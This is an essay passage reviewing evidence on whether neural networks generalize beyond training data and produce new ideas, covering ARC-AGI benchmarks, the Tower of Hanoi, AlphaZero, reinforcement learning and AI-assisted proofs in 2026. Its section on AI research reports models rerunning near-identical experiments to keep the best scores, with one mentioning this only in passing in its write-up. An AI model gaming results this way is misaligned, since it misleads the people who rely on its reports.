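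In both the taxi and Othello experiments, how well networks learned the rules depended largely on the training data. They learned the rules from random moves and learned much less from expert ones. This may be a problem for pretraining on human text, most of which is more like the expert games, because people write down the proof that worked and leave out the failed attempts. Reinforcement learning in a programming environment, by contrast, exposes a model to many failed attempts and their consequences. If the pattern carries over to large models, which nobody has shown, this kind of training should give them better world models than text alone, at least in fields where a program can check the results.

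## Whether trained networks can reason about unfamiliar problems

The taxi network trained on shortest routes gave nearly perfect directions until detours took it off those routes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for almost thirty years that neural networks in general fail this way, doing well on cases like their training data but breaking down on cases that differ in kind, which researchers call out of distribution.

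In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus traces the argument to his 1998 paper, which showed that the small networks of the time failed on simple arithmetic and sentence-prediction tasks when test items fell outside the training range. A year later, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of nonsense sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and they attended longer to "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which keeps it. Standard networks couldn't make this distinction, for much the same reason that a network trained on odd numbers can't copy a final 0. Training had never adjusted the weights that handle the new input. Marcus concluded that the infants, unlike the networks, had learned a rule with variables.

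His argument about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained network generalizes within the space around its training examples, and unreliably beyond it.
2. General intelligence requires handling problems beyond that space.
3. More data enlarges the space but never covers everything that can happen.
4. So larger networks of the same kind, with more data, will not become generally intelligent.

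In *Breaking news*, Marcus grants that current models are not lookup tables and generalize to some degree. He limits his claim to the kinds of network that have dominated the last three decades, so a hybrid of a network and a symbolic program could succeed without refuting him.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the first, whose weak point is the word "space". In the odd-number example, a final 0 clearly lies outside the training data, but nobody can draw the boundary for a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens. A skeptic who draws it after the test can put every success inside and every failure outside, so that no result could count against the premise. Testing the premise requires choosing problems in advance, keeping them from developers, and making sure their rules differ from those of published problems. Marcus would be right if models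 kept failing on such problems while untrained people solved them, but if models solved them reliably, the first premise would be false, at least for that kind of problem.

### Altered arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers at Apple tried a mild version of this test, changing only the names and numbers in existing problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 word problems from a popular collection of school mathematics into templates, which a program filled in to make variants. Anyone who can solve the original can solve the variants. But the scores of more than 20 models varied from one set of variants to the next, and most models did worse on the variants than on the original problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the originals.

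Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The results were weaker evidence for Marcus's view than they first appeared. The largest drops came from small models, and new names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o. The kiwi clause also partly tests whether a reader assumes that every detail is relevant. People who write word problems usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis don't count. The study didn't give people the same questions, so it couldn't show how unusual the models' mistake was. The models tested are now more than two years old and their scores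 are dated, but the templates are still useful because anyone can use them to produce questions that no model has seen.

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), tested models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It used puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. According to Marcus, Claude solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight, and OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told him that giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help. Marcus called the failure embarrassing, since Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957.

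Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with two main objections. The first was that some answers were too long for the models to write out. A tower of N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, the full list would run to more than 300,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, models handled fifteen discs easily. The second objection was that some puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the study had counted these cases as failures.

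The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The one about length explains the failures at fifteen discs but not at eight, where the 255 moves fit into about 2,500 tokens. A steady rate of small errors doesn't explain the failures at eight either. Solving eight discs amounts to solving seven discs twice, with one move in between, so a model that succeeded 80% of the time with seven should have succeeded about 64% of the time with eight. Success rates fell to almost zero instead, so something else went wrong. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who repeated the tests in July 2025, came to a similar conclusion. Their models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble at around eight discs.

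Marcus himself points out another weakness in the study, that many people also fail with eight discs. He replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is reasonable, but it is a higher standard than matching people, and a model that writes a correct ten-line program arguably meets it.

Newer results have come from changes in the setup as well as in the models. Readers of Marcus's post reported correct solutions for eight and nine discs within weeks, although one wondered whether OpenAI had tuned its model for the puzzle. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave a small OpenAI model a rule for choosing the next move, called it separately for each move, and took a vote among several calls to cancel out errors. The model could therefore follow an algorithm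 over a million steps, as long as ordinary software kept track of the discs.

### The ARC puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi is well known and its solution is widely available online, so a network may have seen it in training. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to avoid this problem. He defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so he gave each puzzle its own rule.

A puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of colored "before" and "after" grids, each up to 30 cells on a side. In a simple puzzle, each "before" grid might contain several colored shapes, and each "after" grid only the largest. The solver has to find the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, though version 2 puzzles usually combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation,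 which runs the tests, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for version 1 and 300 seconds for version 2.

The often-quoted human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle. The average participant solved only about 60% of version 2.

Progress on version 1 was slow for years. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first competition in 2020 with about 20%. ARC Prize lists a top competition score of 30% for 2023 and 53% for 2024. The 2024 advance came from test-time training, in which a network keeps adjusting its weights using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, using an enormous amount of computation. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% by November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

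The way the models succeeded partly vindicates Marcus. According to the technical report, language models that answer without a chain of thought still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, after years of growth in pretraining, so adding more text had not been enough. But the systems that succeeded were also neural networks trained by gradient descent.

Version 2 remained difficult for AI systems for about a year and a half. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, a system built around a commercial model reached 54% in December 2025. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026. Cheap systems improved almost as much. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner of the next competition scored 91.25% with a solution that runs offline.

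The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that all of this progress reflects the ability to handle new problems. ARC files store colors as numbers, and the foundation's prompt for Google's Gemini 3 didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which color. Gemini's chain of thought nevertheless contained "Green (3)", the correct code, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer could go further by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, checking the solutions automatically and training on millions of them. The private test puzzles would then fall within the space around the training examples, so a score of 98.5% would not refute Marcus's first premise.

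### Games without instructions

The foundation set up its own studio to make games for version 3, which came out in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colors and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The foundation also tried to make training on similar material less useful. It keeps 110 of the 135 games private, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. To check that two games differ, the designers ask whether a single program that solves both could be much shorter than two separate programs. They also reject a level if random play would solve it more than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation uses it only if at least two finish it on their first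 encounter.

An AI's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions people need and a is the number the AI needs. The extra reward for needing fewer actions than people is capped at a small amount. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more. An agent that finished only the first of five levels in every game, taking about 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would score 0.5% overall.

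That was the best score at launch. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's May 2026 review of 160 games played by these two newer models, describes their errors. Often a model correctly identified an action's local effect but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. In other cases it dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one. At that point version 3 looked like strong evidence for Marcus, because untrained people could finish games on which the best models scored close to zero.

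| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats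 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, thinks settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not.

Some of the early failure therefore came from forgetting rather than an inability to generalize. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. But the memory settings can't explain all of the improvement, since the standard score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months.

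The latest models also learn the games quickly. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people. Astra kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. When it could also run code, in a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and it checked these predictions against what happened on the screen.

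The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, far more than the human testers, who got about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished. But high scores no longer require that much money. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a compressed open model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. None of its weights were trained on the test games, and during play it learned only by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

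These results are strong evidence against the first premise as Marcus usually states it. The test games were private, their rules were new, and players could not win them by guessing. A skeptic can reply that OpenAI may have trained its models on thousands of similar games, which outsiders can't check, and that the people who built the competition agents had this kind of game in mind. But if practice on some games lets a network work out the unknown rules of another in fewer moves than a person needs, then the "space around the training examples" includes many new problems, and being confined to it is less of a limitation.

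The evidence doesn't extend to every kind of problem. The games are deterministic and have a definite goal, and the player can tell when a level is complete. The technical report argued in March that reasoning models can master any field that the underlying model covers well and that provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Version 3 provides such feedback, so it can't show how models perform without it. ARC Prize doesn't regard the perfect score as proof of AGI, and plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test the ability to invent new ideas.

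### What a program without a neural network can do

Marcus has long recommended symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit rules, as at least half of the solution. The ARC puzzles allow a direct comparison between symbolic programs and trained networks. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver that contains no neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026).

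AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It scores each candidate on its length and its errors, in line with Occam's razor. For the puzzle about the largest shape, "keep the biggest object" would score better than a long list of instructions for individual cells. Its evolutionary search alters promising programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written detectors for features such as objects and symmetry guide the search.

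AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles in version 2 (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, less than a five-thousandth of what the winning neural entry of 2025 cost. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with that entry, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either could alone. So the two methods solve partly different puzzles, which supports Marcus's case for hybrids.

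AlexNot's result doesn't show that networks need help from explicit rules. GPT-6.2 solves about seven times as large a share of ARC-AGI-2, though the two were tested on different sets of puzzles. Small networks have also done well without first being trained on internet text. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score. Faisal mentions a later network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger offer their program as proof that explicit rules can contribute a lot at very low cost, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

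### Whether developers patch failures one at a time

A skeptic can accept all of these scores and still doubt what they mean. For example, the skeptic may suspect that developers fix embarrassing failures one by one, so that models appear to improve in general when they have only learned the answers to their critics' questions.

The economist Gary Smith has collected such failures for years. *Retroactively Validated Hype*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reprints an exchange about a chess variant in which knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves. This changes only the names of the pieces, but OpenAI's o1 praised the variant's "fresh layer of complexity". Smith then proposed tic-tac-toe on a board rotated by 90 degrees, which also leaves the game unchanged, and the chatbot recommended rotating the board to the left to challenge expert players.

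Readers of the post tried the chess question on newer models. GPT-5.2 caught the trick immediately when it used a chain of thought. Gemini 3 missed it in its fast mode but identified its mistake in its slower mode. One reader pointed out that the example was already online, where a model could have found it, and another claimed that companies generate training data to correct every published glitch. Gelman expected the companies to look for a more general fix than a patch. One commenter explained that the distinction between the two is blurry because nobody can edit a single answer in a network, and training on new examples always changes its behavior elsewhere too.

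How far an improvement spreads therefore matters most, and anyone can measure it. For the chess question, a tester would write a few dozen new puzzles in which a change makes no difference, such as sudoku with letters instead of digits, and mix in others where a similar change does matter, such as chess in which only the bishops move differently. A model patched for Smith's published examples would do well on those and badly on the new puzzles. It might also answer that nothing had changed when something had. The tester should keep the new puzzles offline and use a model whose weights predate them.

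The ARC results rule out the crudest form of patching, because developers can't train on the answers to games they have never seen. The results fit better with broader patching, in which developers train models for one type of test after another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2, but 2.55% on version 3. What it had learned from grid puzzles hardly carried over to games. The leading models of early 2026 showed the same gap.

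The fourth version, due in a matter of months, will test this by giving existing models a format that nobody has trained them for. If scores start near zero again and then climb within a year, that will support the skeptics' view that progress comes one genre at a time. A high score on the first day would be very hard to explain as patching.

### Whether high scores hide shortcuts

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worries that a model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her proposal to study AI with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, and her example of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could answer correctly only when he could see a questioner who knew the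 answer. Hans was watching for a slight change in the questioner's posture when he reached the right number.

In 2025, Mitchell and her colleagues gave models puzzles modeled on ARC and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. When the models received the grids as images, they often stated the right rule but failed to apply it, so accuracy alone would have understated how often they found the rule.

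Asking a model for the rule is an imperfect test because its explanation may not match what it did, as Claude's account of its own addition shows. A better test uses problems where the shortcut and the rule give different answers. Suppose that in every example of the "largest shape" puzzle, the largest shape is also the leftmost. A solver that keeps the leftmost shape gets every puzzle right until someone moves the largest shape to the other side. Pfungst's experiments likewise varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see.

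Shortcuts are harder to sustain in the games of version 3, because a wrong idea about the rules leads to wasted moves, which lower the score sharply. To let Astra finish nearly every level in fewer moves than people, a shortcut would have to predict the game almost as well as the real rules do. Mitchell raised a broader doubt in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Riley (2026), saying that language models did not yet have the world models and the capacity for analogy that new situations demand. She was speaking in March, when no model had scored above 1% on version 3.

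Two changes to the same games would test her doubt. One would replace a game's colors and shapes but keep its rules, which should make no difference to a player who knows the rules. The other would keep the appearance but alter one rule halfway through. People would notice the change within a few moves, and a model that had learned the rules should adjust its play about as quickly, while a model that relied on appearances would continue as before.

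## Whether trained networks can produce new ideas

The player of an ARC game has to discover rules that the game's designers already know. A skeptic can accept that models are good at this and still doubt that they can have an idea nobody has had before. The usual argument is:

1. A language model learns from work that people have already done.
2. A system that learns from existing work can only recombine it.
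3. A new idea is more than a recombination of old ones.
4. So a language model can't produce a new idea.

The argument that trained networks only recombine what they learned, and so cannot produce new ideas, depends on what "recombine" means. Every English sentence recombines 26 letters, and every proof recombines a few axioms and rules of inference. In this broad sense people only recombine too, yet they produce new ideas, so recombining can produce them. If recombining means joining known techniques in fairly predictable ways, it plausibly cannot produce new ideas, but then the claim that networks only recombine needs evidence.

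### Generalizing into a missing dimension

The philosopher Toby Ord (2024) uses geometry to describe what recombination might leave out. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* distinguishes three ways of generalizing from examples. Interpolation estimates what lies between the examples, extrapolation estimates what lies beyond them in directions where they already vary, and hyperpolation, Ord's own term, estimates what lies in a direction where they don't vary at all.

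One of Ord's examples is a curve that turns out to be a slice of a cone. For a numerical version, suppose someone carries an instrument along a straight road and records its readings without knowing what it measures.

| Position on the road (km) | 0 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |

Predicting the reading at 7 km is interpolation, and predicting it at 35 km is extrapolation. The formula √(x² + 144) fits all four readings and gives 13.9 at 7 km and 37 at 35 km. Predicting a reading off the road, where nobody has taken one, is hyperpolation. Since 144 is 12², the formula gives the distance, by Pythagoras's theorem, to a point 12 km to the side of the road's starting point. If the instrument measures the distance to a transmitter there, we can calculate the reading anywhere in the region. Someone who leaves the road at 5 km and walks 12 km at a right angle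 to it should see a reading of 5 on the transmitter's side and about 24.5 on the other. The readings from the road don't determine which side the transmitter is on.

The guess is reasonable because the formula for the whole plane is simpler than the formula for the slice. If y is the distance from the transmitter in the second direction, the formula becomes √(x² + y²), without the arbitrary 144. Ord thinks much creative science works like this, and gives Mendelian inheritance and non-Euclidean geometry as examples of ideas that opened a new direction.

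With these definitions, "language models only interpolate" is almost certainly false if taken literally. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when each example consists of many numbers, a new case almost never lies between the old ones. As a rough illustration, with 1,999 random examples, a new case has a 99.9% chance of falling between the lowest and highest values of any one number. If each case consists of 10,000 independent numbers, the chance that every number falls in range is about 1 in 22,000. Networks that recognize new photographs are therefore doing more than interpolating.

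Hyperpolation is harder to identify in a language model. Ord's strict definition covers points that cannot be written as a weighted sum of the examples with weights that add up to 1. Once there are more examples than dimensions, such sums can usually reach every point. Ord therefore suggests a looser version, in which natural data lie near a curved surface and hyperpolation means leaving it. Nobody can specify that surface for human writing, so this version has the same weakness as Marcus's "space around the training examples". Ord's evidence that the models of 2024 were bad at hyperpolation was indirect, namely that none of them seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science.

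Ord's essay also describes evolution as a process that left the surface without foresight. It got from single cells to eyes and wings because mutations can reach any DNA sequence in small steps and the environment tested each result. A language model can likewise write any string of tokens, but it also needs some way to tell which strings are good.

### How AlphaZero learned without human examples

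AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how far such a test can take a network. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human games. Its network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

1. Before each move, a search program uses the network's outputs to explore 800 continuations. It spends more of them on moves that turn out well, so the share π that each move receives is a better guide than the network's first impression.
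2. The program plays both sides of the game in this way until the game ends with a result z.
3. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower (z − v)² − Σ π ln(p), plus a small penalty on large weights. This brings the forecasts closer to the results and the first impressions closer to the conclusions of the search.

Suppose the network gives a strange-looking sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it wins and uses 600 of the 800 continuations on it. Training then raises that probability toward 75%. The next search starts from better guesses and can find moves that the last one missed.

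After about nine hours of training at chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The network was trained without any human games, so it can't have been recombining them. Gradient descent can therefore produce knowledge that isn't in any human example, as long as something tests the network's attempts.

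Board games are unusually easy to learn without human examples. The rules provide a perfect simulator, every game has a definite result, and even two players who move at random will produce some wins to learn from. A network that wrote random tokens would almost never write a valid proof, which is why language models start from human text.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to language models

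That starting point may also limit them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each model got k attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right (a measure called pass@k). A single attempt measures how reliable a model is, while many attempts give an idea of which problems it can solve at all.

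Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

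On every set of problems Yue and colleagues tried, the trained models solved more on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one collection of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was correct. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests. The researchers concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already reach and had added no new kinds of reasoning.

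Yue and colleagues attribute their results to the training methods of the time, not to reinforcement learning in general, and they contrast those results with its success in Go. The math models they studied had trained mostly on standard collections of school and competition problems, which left little to discover. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, can take a model beyond its base. Order could matter because a model has nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a problem fail, since each attempt then scores exactly the group's average. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail more than 99.9% of the time. Practice on easier problems can raise the success rate until the model solves the hard one often enough to learn from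 it.

The pass@k measure is also less informative about long pieces of work. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps in a row and a base model gets each one right half the time. It can get any single step right within a few attempts, but it will complete the proof only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the proof 37% of the time. Training has only "brought out" an existing ability at each step, but the trained model can prove something that the base model never would in practice.

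In a sense, AlphaZero's untrained network could also already produce its winning games, because it gave every legal game some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues note that with enough attempts even random tokens would contain a correct solution, so they kept to about a thousand attempts. Their result is good evidence about short training runs on small models, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer training can achieve. The best test of that is whether models have since done something new.

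### The mathematics of 2026

Skeptics had good reason to distrust early announcements. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found solutions already in the literature, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts, quoting TechCrunch.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and an innovative one that drew on ideas from a distant field. People substantially improved on the result within weeks.

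#### The Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each person in a group wears a hat in one of several colors, and each rule links two people so that the color of either hat determines the other ("Ana wears red exactly when Ben wears blue"). It is easy to check whether all the rules can hold together, because choosing one person's hat settles the hats of everyone linked to them. But Khot conjectured that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can.

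Many other results depended on this one. Suppose, for example, that a teacher wants to split a class into two teams, with as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite teams. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split would. If the conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee a better percentage unless every NP problem can be solved efficiently.

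Lean has verified the proof. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 proofs when OpenAI released them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found that the paper had many irrelevant citations and was almost unreadable without an AI's help, but that it also contained "a completely new bizarre code".

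A code here is a way of writing out a solution with enough redundancy that someone can detect a mistake by reading only a few places in it. Proofs in the field had mostly relied on a few standard codes, such as the "long code", and Moshkovitz said the new proof used neither that code nor its shorter relative. She still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. But an expert well placed to recognize known techniques thought the central construction was new, which is strong evidence against the claim that models can only recombine existing ideas.

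Human researchers were also making major progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when rumors of the AI proof spread in September.

Another result in the same release is hard to explain as repetition of expert opinion. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out every possible quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable lookup table. OpenAI's models proved that it could, and Aaronson writes that most experts had expected the opposite.

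#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. As Aaronson states it, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n is about what it would be if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), and that the error never grows much faster than √n. For n = 1,000,000, this estimate gives about 78,627 primes. The true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well below √n = 1,000.

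Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who obtained the proof with Claude, described how they divided the work in an announcement reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge says he brought together two different ideas in a simplified setting and steered toward a similar situation for the real problem. From then on, he says, Claude was far ahead of him. The whole effort took about six weeks.

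The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem in the 1960s. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because finding them means taking derivatives, and a whole number has no derivative in the ordinary sense.

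Claude proposed chaining together "theta lifts", with each lift standing in for one more repetition. The theta lift is an operation, already known to mathematicians, that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. The idea astonished Alpöge, a specialist who had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and he expected this line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Because the ingredients were known, this may be recombination, but mathematicians win prizes for recombination of this kind.

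Lean checks each step of a proof against fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the model. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how all 175,187 files were checked in full, including by a second, independently written program. The check also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Rubinstein explains why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that passed six different checkers and had about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

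People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but thirteen of its steps still rely on the Lean version. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas. This delay affects how useful the proof is to people but has no bearing on whether it is new.

#### What a skeptic can still say about the proofs

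Alpöge guided the Riemann proof, so it isn't a clean test of what a model can do alone. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came in a release of 372 results, and people probably didn't steer each of those closely. Companies also choose which results to announce. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that when OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Nobody outside the companies knows the ratio of successes to failures. That ratio matters for judging how reliable the models are, but a single new construction refutes the claim that they can never produce one.

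### Where models fell short as researchers

The same generation of models did much worse at improving AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. The method had to improve on a strong existing one by as much as a recent human-invented technique did. In that technique, a language model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

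GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seemed to come from known methods. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. This makes a useless method look good, because the best of 20 runs beats the true mean by almost two standard deviations on average. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

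A further test complicates this apparent support for the claim about recombination. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had evidently been trained on the paper, still didn't match the original result. Neither did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the paper's text. A lack of ideas doesn't explain these failures, because the models already had access to the idea. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains a bottleneck too. The standard was also high, since most people who try to invent a training method presumably don't match a published success either.

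In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that have no score to improve. They gave each of the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables is given data unlike its training data. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

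The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Their first hypotheses were similar to the ones the human authors had started with, but they lacked judgment about how to pursue them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model, got nowhere, and concluded that no such signal would help, which one author called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent.

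Each agent also had access to a separate AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision and made many of the criticisms that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the submissions. When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain the failures. Both models are now out of date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues judged in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Still, these studies show a large gap between being able to prove a famous conjecture and being able to decide what to do next when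 an experiment fails.

### Whether success depends on checkable answers

A natural explanation for the gap is that a program can check a proof but can't judge the quality of a research project. Many skeptics now make this their main objection. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and an agent that tries thousands of approaches needs a way to discard the bad ones. Both are available in mathematics but not in most of life, so the successes of 2026 may reveal little about general intelligence.

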